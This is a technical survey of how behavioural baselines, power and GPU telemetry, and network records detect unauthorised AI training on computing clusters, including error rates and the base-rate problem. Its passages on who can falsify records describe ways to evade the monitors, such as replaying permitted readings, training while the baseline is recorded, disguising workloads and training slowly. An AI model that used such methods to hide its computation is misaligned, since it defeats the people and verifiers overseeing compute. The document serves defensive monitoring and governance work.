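# Behavioural Baselines for Detecting Anomalous Training Jobs and Process Chains in AI and High-Performance Computing Clusters

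## Training jobs, process chains and the data a cluster records about them

A behavioural baseline is a statistical description of normal or approved activity on a computer system. Monitoring software compares new activity with the baseline and flags anything that differs too much. A cluster is a group of networked machines that work together on large calculations. Its baseline may describe how approved work uses the processors, memory, power and network, or which programs normally start which others. The clusters covered here train AI models or run scientific calculations, which is known as high-performance computing (HPC). Most of them depend on GPUs, chips that carry out many simple calculations at once.

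Signature scanning, the older detection method, searches files, memory, processes or traffic for patterns from known malicious or forbidden software. It can find a familiar cryptocurrency miner, but it has little to match when somebody trains an unapproved model with PyTorch, because permitted jobs use the same library. The two jobs differ in whether they match an approved configuration, which specifies the program, model size, batch size, number of GPUs, way of splitting the work, duration and network access. A baseline can detect departures from that configuration only if they show up in the data, and which ones do depends on how a training job runs.

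### From submission to the first training step

A job begins as a request to a scheduler, the program that allocates a cluster's machines to its users. Many scientific clusters use Slurm as their scheduler, and many commercial ones use Kubernetes. The request waits until enough machines are free and no higher-priority job is ahead of it.

Li, Zhi and colleagues (2025), in *BootSeer*, describe what happens next at ByteDance, where they recorded more than 28,000 jobs on one cluster in a week. Each machine fetches a container image, a packaged copy of the job's software, which is 25–40 GB at ByteDance. It then installs any software missing from the image, runs health checks and starts background monitoring programs. The user's Python program starts only after these steps, then sets up the model and loads the last saved checkpoint. On a job with 11,520 GPUs, launching the workers took 21 seconds,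 setting up the model 41 seconds, and loading the checkpoint a little over three minutes.

The same sequence leaves a process chain, in which each program starts the next. PyTorch's *torchrun (Elastic Launch)* documents a common launcher. The scheduler runs a shell script, the script runs torchrun on every machine, and torchrun starts and monitors one Python worker per GPU. On a machine with eight GPUs, an observer would therefore expect one launcher with eight near-identical children, which may start their own helpers to load data, but would find it odd for a worker to open an interactive shell.

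Restarts are normal in training jobs. If one worker fails, torchrun stops all the workers and restarts them. One ByteDance job on 4,864 GPUs went through 26 full startups in 21 hours, ten of them for debugging. Package installers, mass restarts and newly changed software are routine on such a cluster, and a process baseline that lacked them would repeatedly flag engineers' ordinary work.

### One training step

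Once running, the job repeats the same step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, each GPU runs its share of a batch of examples through the model. In the backward pass, it computes gradients, which give the direction each parameter should move to reduce the error. The GPUs exchange gradients so every copy of the model makes the same change, and the optimiser update then applies that change to the parameters.

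The forward and backward passes are mostly arithmetic. The backward pass needs about twice as much of it as the forward pass, as Rahman and Tajdari (2026) note in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, so training on a given amount of text takes roughly three times the arithmetic of running the model on it. The optimiser update does little arithmetic but reads and writes a great many numbers, so memory speed probably limits it. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 GPU and found that the update shows up as a brief, deep dip in power. The dip occurs because heavy arithmetic pushes a chip to its power limit, while memory traffic and communication typically do not, as Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) report in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization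 of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, based on Meta's experience with 83,000 GPUs.

Network traffic also follows the training step. When a model is too large for one GPU, engineers often put successive groups of layers on different machines. Machines holding adjacent groups then exchange small messages of constant size throughout the step. At the end, the machines exchange gradients in a heavy burst of flows that vary in size. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to tell the two kinds of traffic apart. Engineers may also split single operations across GPUs, which creates so much traffic that they usually keep it inside one machine, where it never reaches a network switch.

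This activity makes the cluster's power draw rise and fall in a repeating cycle. The high-power part takes up 55–80% of each cycle, according to the profiling behind *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) uses step lengths of one to ten seconds. An Nvidia H100 is rated at 700 W and idles at about 100 W. Because the GPUs wait for one another, their power swings add up instead of cancelling. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) reports that the combined swing of 16 GPUs is 96–97% of the sum of their individual swings. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that large clusters may shed 80–95% of their load within a fraction of a second, every few seconds at the end of a step and less predictably at checkpoints, restarts and faults.

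The length of a training step depends on model size, batch size, how the work is split, the network and the hardware (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*). This is useful for monitoring because the approved configuration specifies all of these except the hardware, so a user who doubles the batch size without saying so should change the step length. But overheating GPUs and congested links also change it by tens of percent, for tens of seconds to hours.

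### How other work differs

Inference, the running of a finished model, has no backward pass, gradient exchange or optimiser update. In a language model, the prefill phase reads the prompt in a short burst of heavy arithmetic, then the decode phase produces the answer piece by piece at lower power. Serving software adds and removes requests at every decode step, so the work keeps changing and, according to Kimpson and colleagues, has no steady rhythm. Their power traces come from a model they built, with amplitudes they chose, so their claim is more a reasoned expectation than a measurement of a data centre.

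Scientific simulation is harder to sum up. Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, examined 75,703 jobs from one month on Perlmutter, an American supercomputer for open science. Memory speed rather than arithmetic speed limited 81% of them, and 85% ran on a single machine. Number format is a better clue to whether a job is simulation or AI. Simulations often need double-precision arithmetic, whereas AI work relies on tensor cores, circuits that multiply matrices at lower precision. The Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference* lists double-precision activity as an input for classifying HPC work. The clue is not conclusive, because plenty of scientific code uses single precision or tensor cores.

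A cryptocurrency miner repeatedly computes hashes for a chance at a reward. Its GPUs have no gradients to exchange, so one would expect a steady load and little network traffic beyond short messages to a mining pool.

### The records, their rates and their defects

Scheduler logs record who ran what, when, and on which machines. Slurm also samples the processor and memory use of running tasks, every 30 seconds by default, according to *sacct showing incorrect MaxRSS values*, a support reply from its developer, SchedMD. If an administrator sets the interval to zero to avoid interfering with jobs, Slurm takes only one reading, at the end. Slurm can store fuller series on energy, file access and network use, but SchedMD's *Profiling Using HDF5 User Guide* says this is off by default, and that users can override the choice of data and the sampling rate and own the resulting files. That control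 makes the series poor evidence against a user with something to hide, though they are useful to an engineer tuning a job.

NVML, Nvidia's management library, is the source of GPU data with the lowest overhead. Rahman and Tajdari read nine values from it once a second (utilisation, memory, power, temperature, clock speeds and traffic to the host machine) and measured no slowdown. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) treats the power value as an average over one second and prefers the chip's running energy total for short intervals. A one-second average flattens a one-second pulse almost completely, and one reading per second cannot resolve a cycle shorter than two seconds. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) found that AMD's software smooths its readings in a similar way. An older survey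 of 70 Nvidia GPUs, *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023), found that the power error was roughly 5% and that the averaging window could change with the driver version. A baseline fitted before a driver update might therefore raise alarms afterwards even if the workload has not changed.

Hardware performance counters, circuits that count events inside the chip, give more detail than "GPU utilisation", which is the share of time in which any program was running on the chip. A program that continuously occupies a fifth of the chip's processing units scores 100% on utilisation and 20% on the counter for active units. Nvidia's tool for reading these counters, DCGM, samples once a second by default and at most ten times a second, with little overhead. NVIDIA's *Profiling* specifies that it needs administrator rights. Collection stops for the whole machine whenever an engineer pauses it to use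 a developer's profiler, so a gap in the record does not prove tampering. Working clusters often sample more slowly. Nvidia's exporter, which passes the readings on to other software, has a default interval of 30 seconds, according to NVIDIA's *Collecting GPU Telemetry*, and Perlmutter has an interval of ten seconds, which users cannot change. Rahman and Tajdari cite a slowdown of 1,200–5,300% for profilers that examine each small GPU program in turn, which makes them impractical for continuous use.

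Network switches can copy traffic records to a separate server without adding load to the job. Each record holds the start time, addresses, size and duration of a flow. The network's owner controls these records.

Power can be measured at several levels, from a single GPU to a whole building. Ardestani and colleagues found that the power supplies in Meta's racks consistently overstate consumption, and corrected the supplies' readings using sensors in the panels that feed several racks. Sampling rates differ enormously. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe took ten million samples a second from one GPU, but this method requires a physical visit to every monitored board. Kimpson and colleagues expect about ten samples a second from a meter on a rack or a building.

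Process chains come from operating-system audit logs. Linux can record each program as it starts, along with its parent process, user and arguments. It logs every event instead of sampling, so the overhead grows with the number of events. Anyone with administrator rights on the machine can turn off the recording or delete the entries stored there, but not copies already sent elsewhere.

### Error rates

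A detector usually scores telemetry (the measurements a cluster records about itself) in windows of a few seconds to a minute. Its detection rate, or recall, is the share of unauthorised windows or jobs that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of legitimate ones that it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged windows or jobs that are unauthorised.

Rahman and Tajdari report recall of 98.90%, a false-positive rate of 3.06% and precision of 97.39% for a detector designed to detect any training, tested on undisguised work. Unlike recall and the false-positive rate, precision also depends on the mix of work, and 867 of the 1,404 runs in their collection were training. On a cluster where one job in a thousand is illicit, the same detector would have far lower precision, because false alarms from about 3% of the innocent jobs would far outnumber the illicit jobs it caught.

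### Who can falsify what

How much a record can be trusted depends on who is under suspicion. The first three columns of the table are for a monitor that belongs to the cluster's owner, and the last is for one that belongs to an outside verifier.

| Record | Intruder | Authorised user | Cloud tenant | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose of a job | Yes, with a stolen account | Yes | Yes | Yes |
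| Scheduler's log of times and machines | Only with control of the scheduler | No | No | Yes |
| Process audit log | With administrator rights | No | Yes, inside a rented system | Yes |
| NVML and hardware performance counters | With administrator rights | No | If the tenant runs the GPU driver | Yes |
| Traffic records from switches | Only with control of the network | No | No | Yes |
| External power meter | No | No | No | Not if the verifier owns and guards it |

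An intruder using a stolen ordinary account looks much like a legitimate user. An intruder with administrator rights can corrupt everything that software on that machine reports, but data from network switches and power panels can still be used to check those reports.

The authorised user has a real account and an approved allocation, but uses it for something else. They can give a job any name and decline Slurm's optional profiling, but cannot interfere with the counters that administrators collect. Their remaining option is to alter the work itself, for example by mixing training with inference so that accurate readings look innocent. The other three can also do this, though it generally slows the work.

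Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud tenant controls ordinary programs but not the host's operating system or hardware, so the provider can trust its NVML readings. The assumption fails when a tenant rents whole machines and installs the operating system, because the tenant then controls the driver that answers NVML queries. Providers may also know very little about the work they host. On the platform that Jiang and colleagues studied, staff could see which machines a tenant had rented but not how many jobs ran there or how each was set up, so the team used switch records.

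The hardest case is an operator who owns the data centre and answers to an outside verifier, such as an inspector under an international agreement. The operator can invent NVML readings, or replay those of a permitted job while a forbidden one runs. Rahman and Tajdari concede that their method works here only if the hardware protects the readings, signs them on their way to the verifier and guarantees that the monitoring software is genuine. The verifier could instead test the GPU directly. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes cryptographic puzzles whose timing reveals whether a chip is busy with other work. The verifier could also use its own sensor. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) considers an operator who controls all the software but cannot touch the probe on the power cable. Even then, the verifier has to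 record the baseline on the operator's machines, and an operator who runs training during that recording can cause the detector to accept training as normal.

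## How a baseline is built and why false alarms limit it

To build a baseline, an engineer records approved work, cuts the recordings into time windows, reduces each window to a few numbers and fits a model of how those numbers normally vary. The model then scores new windows by how unusual they are. Each window that scores above a threshold raises a flag, and a persistence rule sets how many flags trigger an alarm.

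### Windows and features

A window has to be long enough to contain the pattern it is meant to detect. If a training step lasts five seconds, the window needs to cover several steps for software to measure the step length reliably. But longer windows delay the alarm and dilute brief activity. Ten seconds of hidden training fill a ten-second window but make up only a sixth of a one-minute window.

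The numbers computed from a window are its features. They can describe level, such as average power, or rhythm, such as the strongest repeating frequency. Kimpson measured the current in one GPU's supply cable about 200,000 times a second and reduced each five-second window from about a million readings to 25 features. None of the 25 depends on the overall size of the current. A change that raised the current without altering its pattern would therefore leave them unchanged, and no model using only those features could detect it.

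A one-class model learns only from permitted work, whereas a classifier learns from labelled examples of both permitted and forbidden work. Szalai and Horváth (2026) argue in *RIFT* that classifiers tend to learn the known bad patterns too closely and miss new ones. The models below are one-class models for telemetry. Models for process chains score sequences of program starts in a similar way.

### Distance from the average

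The simplest score is the z-score, the number of standard deviations between a reading and the baseline average:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the reading, μ the average and σ the standard deviation. If an approved job averages 600 W per GPU with a standard deviation of 20 W, a window at 640 W has a z-score of 2. If readings are normally distributed, about 5% lie more than two standard deviations from the average and 0.27% lie more than three.

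Even a 0.27% false alarm rate becomes a problem when a monitor applies a separate limit to every feature. *Anomaly Detection using Autoencoders in High Performance Computing Systems* (Borghesi, Lombardi and colleagues, 2018) used 166 measurements from each machine of an Italian supercomputer. If 166 measurements varied independently, and each had a limit of three standard deviations, 36% of normal sets of readings would break at least one limit. Real measurements are correlated, so the true figure would be lower. Still, *Seeing is believing* (2025), on finding inefficient GPU work, warns that outlier detection on individual metrics is prone to false positives.

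Separate limits can also miss an odd combination of ordinary values. The Mahalanobis distance deals with this by taking account of which features normally rise and fall together. Its square is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is now the whole list of features, μ the list of their averages, and Σ the covariance matrix, which holds the spread of each feature and its relationship with every other. For two features already expressed as z-scores, with correlation ρ between them, the formula becomes

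D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

In an invented example, a window has power 2 standard deviations above average and step time 2.5 above, so neither breaks a limit of three. If the approved runs differed mainly in how much text each step processed, longer steps would go with higher power, here with a correlation of +0.8. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then D² = (4 − 8 + 6.25) / 0.36 = 6.25. For two normally distributed features, 99% of normal windows fall below 9.21, so this window raises no alarm.

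If the runs instead differed mainly because of congested network links, which lengthen a step while the GPUs wait at lower power, the correlation might be −0.8. Then D² = (4 + 8 + 6.25) / 0.36 = 50.7, far above the limit. The same two deviations now raise an alarm because slow steps on this cluster normally draw less power, and a slow step that draws more may contain extra computation.

The Mahalanobis distance works well if normal windows form a single cloud around their average, but on computing clusters they often do not. A GPU that spends half its time idling at 100 W and half working at 600 W averages 350 W, though it may hardly ever run at that level. A window at 350 W would still get the lowest possible anomaly score for power. An engineer can address this by fitting a separate baseline to each kind of work or by using a model that does not need a single centre.

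### Isolation forests and autoencoders

Kimpson's detector uses an isolation forest, which measures how easily random cuts separate a window from the others. The software builds many trees, each from a new random sample of baseline windows. For each tree, it picks a feature at random and cuts the sample in two at a random value of that feature, then cuts each part the same way until every window is alone or the tree reaches a set depth. An unusual window has few neighbours, so on average it takes fewer cuts to isolate.

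Five step times are enough to show the effect: 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 2.3 seconds. The first cut usually falls in the wide gap below 2.3. By the exact formula that Szalai and Horváth give for a single feature, the 2.3-second step takes 1.25 cuts on average and the 1.2-second step 3.41. The forest converts the average number of cuts, h, into a score:

s = 2^(−h/c), with c = 2(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)) − 2(n − 1)/n

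The constant c is a typical number of cuts for a sample of n points, and a point that takes exactly c cuts scores 0.5. For five points c is 2.57, so the odd step scores 0.71 and the ordinary one 0.40.

The forest can handle several separate clusters of normal windows, but correlated features can cause errors. Each cut uses one feature, so the forest approximates a diagonal band of normal points with rectangles, whose corners may cover combinations that never occurred. The window with long steps and high power could fall in such a corner and be treated as normal. Szalai and Horváth designed their method partly to avoid this problem.

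An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. Engineers train it on normal data and restrict it so that it cannot simply copy and has to use regularities, such as the link between a processor's load, power and temperature. When those regularities break, the output differs more from the input. The size of this difference, called the reconstruction error, is the anomaly score.

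Borghesi and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each machine, using five-minute averages of the 166 measurements. To create anomalies, they changed the rule that sets the processors' clock speed. The average error was 1.08 times the training error on normal readings held back from training, and 14.5 times on the altered machines. The first figure would probably be higher for a monitor in service, which has to score readings from future weeks. The team drew its training and test readings at random from the same 66 days, so a test reading would usually have had training readings from minutes before or after it.

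### Changes over time

Some departures are too small to stand out in any one window but last a long time. Change-point detection accumulates the evidence. A common method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, keeps a running total S of how far readings exceed the baseline:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + zₙ − k)

The monitor raises an alarm when the total S passes a limit h. Subtracting the allowance k at every reading keeps S near zero while nothing has changed. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the best k as half the shift one wants to detect, commonly 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation. After such a shift, S climbs by about 0.5 per reading, so an alarm takes about ten readings when h is 5. A limit of three standard deviations on single readings would take about 44 readings to detect the same shift and would raise false alarms slightly more often.

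Ten readings take ten seconds if the monitor reads NVML once a second, and five minutes at the 30-second default of Nvidia's exporter. A lower h shortens the delay but causes more false alarms from random fluctuations, a trade-off that *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) calls the central problem in designing these methods. CUSUM also depends on an accurate reference average. If warm weather slightly raises every reading, the total climbs just as it would for hidden work. If the average comes from the job's own first hour, a job that was unauthorised from the start shows no change.

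### Thresholds and persistence

These scores have no natural cut-off, so someone has to choose one. Kimpson recorded approved work a second time, scored it with the finished model, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores, so 5% of the second set lies above it by design. Fresh recordings matter because a model usually scores its training data as more normal than new data of the same kind. The method needs no examples of misuse, although unauthorised work in either set of recordings can weaken the detector.

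*RUAD* (2022), on fault detection in supercomputers, instead divides each reconstruction error by the largest error in the training data and treats any result of 1 or more as certainly anomalous. The scale therefore depends on a single training error, and if that error is unusually large, later anomalies could look mild.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but it can also miss more misuse, especially when the misuse resembles normal work. Borghesi and colleagues created anomalies by forcing some processors to their lowest speed, which is unusual for a busy machine, and others to their highest, which busy processors tend to reach anyway. Moving the threshold from the 95th to the 99th percentile raised the F-score for anomalies, which combines precision and recall, from 0.92 to 0.98 on a machine with mostly low-speed anomalies, but lowered it from 0.90 to 0.52 on a machine with mostly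 high-speed ones. The team chose the best percentile for each machine by trying several on the known anomalies, which isn't possible for misuse that no one has seen yet.

Very strict thresholds also need a lot of data. Kimpson's second set held 340 windows, enough to roughly place a threshold that 5% of windows exceed, but far too few for one that only one window in 100,000 exceeds. Recording 100,000 five-second windows takes almost six days, and on average only one of them would exceed the stricter threshold.

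A persistence rule offers a cheaper way to cut false alarms. Kimpson's monitor starts an alarm when three of five consecutive windows have flags, and ends it after five windows in a row without one. If 5% of legitimate windows get flags, and do so independently, the chance of at least three in five is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.12%. The rule costs almost nothing when the detector flags 99% of unauthorised windows. If disguise cuts that to 30%, the chance for any five windows is only 16%, though a job lasting hours would still probably trip the alarm at some point.

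Real windows are not independent. Kimpson's monitor starts a new five-second window every second, so five consecutive windows all share one second of data, and a single disturbance in that second can make the monitor flag all five. If five consecutive windows always agreed, the persistence rule would not reduce a 5% false-alarm rate at all. Slower changes also correlate windows that do not overlap. Kimpson's detector flagged 0.1% of idle windows one day and 9% the next. In recordings of a model producing text, it flagged five of 850 windows, each the first of its run, presumably because starting up looks different from steady work.

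Even if the windows are independent, a 0.12% chance of a false alarm per group of five 5-second windows produces about four false alarms per GPU per day, because a day contains 3,456 separate groups. A cluster with 10,000 GPUs would have about 40,000 false alarms a day.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose a cluster runs 10,000 jobs a day, of which one is unauthorised. A detector catches 99% of unauthorised jobs and flags 3% of legitimate ones, close to the rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured on undisguised work. On an average day it raises 0.99 true alarms and 9,999 × 0.03 ≈ 300 false ones. Its precision follows from Bayes' theorem:

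precision = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of jobs that are unauthorised, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. The result is 0.33%, so an engineer who investigates an alarm has one chance in about 300 of finding misuse. Raising detection to 100% barely helps. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) calculates how false alarms limit intrusion detection on a small office network. The network's computers produce a million log records a day, of which 20 (0.002%) come from intrusions, ten from each of two. If a detector flags every intrusion record and one in 100,000 harmless records, 66% of its alarms are real. If it flags only 70% of intrusion records, 58% are real. But if it flags one in 1,000 harmless records, only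 about 2% of its alarms are real, even if it misses no intrusion records. The anomaly detectors with published results at the time had false-alarm rates at least ten times higher than Axelsson's requirement of one in 100,000.

People's reactions to false alarms make the problem worse. Axelsson found no experiments on how computer security staff react to false alarms, but studies of power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false. He also repeated advice from 1948 that burglars should break in during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. An intruder on a cluster could likewise choose the week after a software update, when everyone's jobs look slightly odd.

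Clusters have some advantages over Axelsson's office. A training job may run for days, which gives a monitor many chances to gather evidence, and Axelsson accepts that his assumptions fit such prolonged misuse less well. Automated checks can also filter the alarms before anyone reads them. Suppose a second check in the example above catches 90% of unauthorised jobs and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. If its errors were independent of the first detector's, requiring both flags would leave three false alarms a day and raise precision to about 23%. In practice the errors would probably overlap, because a restart that looks unusual in the power data is likely to look unusual in the network data too.

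Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, suggest another way to reduce false alarms. They identified scientific programs from a rack's power use, and regard comparison with a small, stable set of known-good programs as closer to checking a specification than to ordinary anomaly detection, which suffers considerably from the base-rate problem. A narrower definition of normal can reduce the false-positive rate, but a rate of 3% would still produce 300 false alarms in 10,000 legitimate jobs.

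### When normal behaviour is open-ended

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made a more general case against anomaly detection in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), a paper on computer networks. They argued that machine learning is good at finding things similar to its examples, whereas anomaly detection uses it to recognise new things from examples of the ordinary. This works only if the examples cover everything ordinary, and network traffic varies so much that harmless novelties turn up constantly. Mistakes also matter more in security than in recommending books, because false alarms take up analysts' time. Anomaly detection also identifies only what is unusual, while the analyst needs to know what is harmful.

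Kimpson replies that the owner of a cluster, or an international agreement, can limit permitted behaviour to a fixed list by requiring every workload to be declared in advance. Anything undeclared then counts as an anomaly by rule, even if it is harmless. The result is a declared-work baseline, fitted only to recordings of the declared work. Such a rule would be absurd on an office network, but scientific computing centres already come closer to it. Copos and Peisert note that applicants for computer time must normally list the programs they expect to use.

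The reply is most convincing where a GPU serves one model for months, or where a company has planned a single long training run. It is weaker on a shared research machine. Copos and Peisert cite surveys in which 10–50 applications make up 60–80% of the work at many centres, with the other 20–40% spread across many less common programs. Compiling the same program with different options can also change its power profile, though many centres supply ready-made versions of popular software. Research on AI models is harder still to declare, because few engineers could describe their debugging runs in advance.

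Comparing a job with its declaration also does not show whether an unusual job is harmful. An alarm from Kimpson's detector means that the GPU ran something unlike its declaration, but the score cannot distinguish hidden training from an undeclared physics calculation. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry and may have an innocent explanation. That standard is reasonable if inquiries are rare and take few resources, which depends largely on the false-positive rate.

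### Which departures can show

A change in model size or batch size is among the easiest departures from an approved configuration to measure. The arithmetic in one training step is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text in the batch, so doubling either on the same GPUs should nearly double the time each step takes. Network traffic can be used to distinguish the two changes because, when GPUs hold copies of the same model, the gradients they exchange grow with the model and not with the batch. Someone who secretly trained a model twice as large could halve the batch to keep the step time the same, but the burst of traffic at the end of each step would still double.

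Larger models need more memory, but memory use does not always indicate a model's size because some software reserves nearly all of a GPU's memory at the start.

The scheduler's log records the number of GPUs, so checking it hardly requires a statistical model. Heavy activity on a machine with no assigned job is also suspicious by itself. Telemetry becomes useful when the log may be false, or when a job uses its approved GPUs in an unapproved way. For example, a user might split an allocation of 64 GPUs into two training runs of 32. Each group would then exchange gradients only among its own members, and the timing of the exchanges in the two groups would probably diverge.

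How easily hidden training can be detected depends mostly on how much of it there is. On an idle GPU it is obvious. On a busy one it slows the approved work and adds optimiser updates, but a small amount may be indistinguishable from normal variation. Suppose hidden work lengthens each step by 1%, and step times normally have a standard deviation of 10%. The shift is then a tenth of a standard deviation. If steps varied independently, it would show at three standard errors in the average of 900 steps, which take 75 minutes at five seconds each. But overheating and congestion can alter step times for hours, so neighbouring steps tend to be slow together and averaging helps much less. Someone willing to train slowly can use this to avoid detection, but will get very little training done.

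A different dataset of the same shape is very hard to detect, because a GPU multiplies matrices of a given size with the same number of operations whether they represent cookery books or virology papers. The data might leave small traces, since a chip's power use depends slightly on the numbers it processes, and some models send different kinds of text through different parts of the network. A monitor would have to find those traces among much larger ordinary variations. Copos and Peisert's power sensor could not detect disk activity, because the storage was in other racks. Records of which files a job opened are a better way to detect a change of dataset.

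The purpose of a job is harder still to detect. Two engineers could fine-tune the same model, one to refuse dangerous requests and the other to comply with them, using the same program, batch size, GPUs and hours. The difference lies in the training examples and in what each engineer does with the result. Kimpson's recordings include a run that computed every update and then discarded it, so the model learned nothing. The detector flagged every window of that run, just as it did for real training. Telemetry records the computation, but an investigator has to examine the data, the code and the finished model to learn its purpose.

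## Laboratory tests: recognising programs from power, GPU counters and network traffic

Programs are easiest to recognise in a laboratory, where researchers choose the programs, run each one many times, usually on otherwise idle machines, and nobody tries to hide anything. The researchers train a detector on some of the recordings and test it on the rest. How they divide the recordings strongly affects what the score means for a working cluster. If the training and test sets both contain runs of one program with the same input, the detector only has to recognise a repeat. To catch misuse, it has to detect that a program resembles nothing in its training data, which few of these studies tested.

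### Power from a rack of machines

Supercomputing centres started this research because they could not rely on the program names in their logs. Users can change a program's name, and often it is just a.out, the default that many compilers assign. Between 2015 and 2017, Copos and Peisert tried to identify programs from electric current instead. They used one sensor to record the current supplied to a rack of 36 machines at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, taking 120 readings a second. The machines ran the programs on CPUs, not GPUs.

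The researchers ran each of 12 benchmark programs, which imitate common scientific calculations, 50 times with the same input. They cut the recordings into two-second windows and gave the features of four consecutive windows at a time to a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the program's name. They excluded two programs because runs shorter than 32 seconds gave too little data. The table shows the results for the other ten when each ran alone. Precision is the share of times the forest was right when it gave a particular program's name.

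| Program | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| AMG, GTC and MiniFE (each) | 100% | 100% |
| BT | 93.6% | 97.0% |
| LU | 89.2% | 100% |
| SP | 94.3% | 84.0% |
| MG | 100% | 54.5% |
| EP | 51.1% | 76.2% |
| IS | 17.0% | 100% |
| CG | 50.0% | 3.3% |

The three programs with perfect scores drew far more current than the rest. EP's current is almost constant and CG's looks similar, so the forest kept confusing the two. It also labelled parts of most other programs as IS, so although it recognised every IS window, five out of six windows it labelled IS came from other programs.

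A rack normally runs several jobs at once. Copos and Peisert simulated this by adding recordings together, which works because the currents of separate machines add up. Precision and recall for MiniFE stayed at about 93% when its recording was combined with those of ten other programs, but average accuracy fell as the number of jobs grew. Precision fell more than recall, so a crowded rack would mainly produce more false alarms. Recognising programs on a real rack might be even harder, because the sums leave out any effect of one job on another, such as competition for the network.

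Copos and Peisert saw the method as a check against known-good programs, in which a job that matched none of them would deserve a look, but the experiment did not test that step. All ten programs appeared in both the training and the test data, and the forest always output one of their names, so it would have mislabelled a cryptocurrency miner as one of the ten. Detecting the miner would require a further rule, such as rejecting any window on which the trees' predictions differ too much. Copos and Peisert concede that their method can identify only the programs in its training data.

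### Readings from the GPU

A program that calculates on a GPU may leave the main processor almost idle, so monitoring the processor can miss it. Zou, Ge and colleagues therefore used data from the GPU and its driver in *Detecting Anomalous Computation with RNNs on GPU-Accelerated HPC Machines* (2020). They collected 83 authorised programs, mostly from standard benchmark suites, and 17 unauthorised ones, such as cryptocurrency miners and password crackers. They had no data from real misuse, so they took the unauthorised programs from public sites such as GitHub, according to *Safeguarding the Nation's Supercomputers* (2020), published by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, where part of the team worked.

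The team took regular readings of power, utilisation and memory. They also logged driver events, including when each kernel (a small program that runs on the GPU) started, how long it ran, and when data moved on or off the chip. Nvidia's standard monitoring tool lost about 30% of its samples on average, so the detector had to fill the gaps. The detector used recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry forward a summary of earlier items. Its accuracy exceeded 95% on three generations of GPU.

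If every program contributed equally to the test, a detector that called everything authorised would score 83%, and one with 95% accuracy and no false alarms could still miss 29% of the unauthorised work. The team's conference slides do not describe how they divided the runs, or whether the test included any program that was missing from the training data. Kevin Barker, one of the researchers, told PNNL that the system could flag work that "looks strange", but a classifier with two categories may label a strange program as authorised. The result is better evidence that the system can recognise those 17 programs than that it can detect new kinds of misuse.

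Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, set the finer task of naming the neural network that a job was training. Their data came from 3,430 jobs on a working cluster at MIT, each labelled with one of 26 network designs. Some designs are very similar, such as VGG11, VGG16 and VGG19, which differ mainly in their number of layers. Each example was a minute of utilisation, memory, temperature and power readings from one GPU, taken about nine times a second.

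The best detector, a random forest, identified the right design 93.02% of the time. It summarised each minute as 28 numbers describing how much the readings varied and which ones rose and fell together. These numbers retain little information about the order of events, yet the forest slightly outperformed recurrent networks that processed the whole sequence. It reached that accuracy on the middle minute of each job. On the first minute, no method exceeded 83.2%, possibly because many programs load and prepare their data in similar ways. The result supports the idea that telemetry can reveal a change of model within an approved training job, at least once the job has finished starting up.

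But the test may have been too easy. The dataset contained about 18,000 GPU recordings, an average of more than five per job. The team used 80% for training and 20% for testing, and the paper does not state that they kept recordings from the same job together. If they did not, a test recording from a five-GPU job would have a 99.8% chance of having at least one other recording from that job in the training set. GPUs in the same job usually do nearly identical work, so the detector could score well by matching these recordings. All 26 designs also appeared in the training data, so the test included no unknown designs.

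Working clusters often provide less data. Perlmutter records one reading every ten seconds, which gives six readings a minute instead of 540. Cankur and colleagues left out jobs shorter than three minutes because such jobs typically had too few readings to analyse. Rahman and Tajdari's results show that one reading a second can be enough to tell undisguised training from other work, which is a simpler task.

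A more recent experiment is much weaker evidence. Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026), in *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, recorded six conditions on Nvidia L40S GPUs for five minutes each, taking ten NVML readings a second. The three normal conditions were an idle GPU, imitation training and imitation inference. The other three imitated a cryptocurrency miner, the theft of a model's data, and Rowhammer, an attack that reads the same parts of memory so often that neighbouring bits flip.

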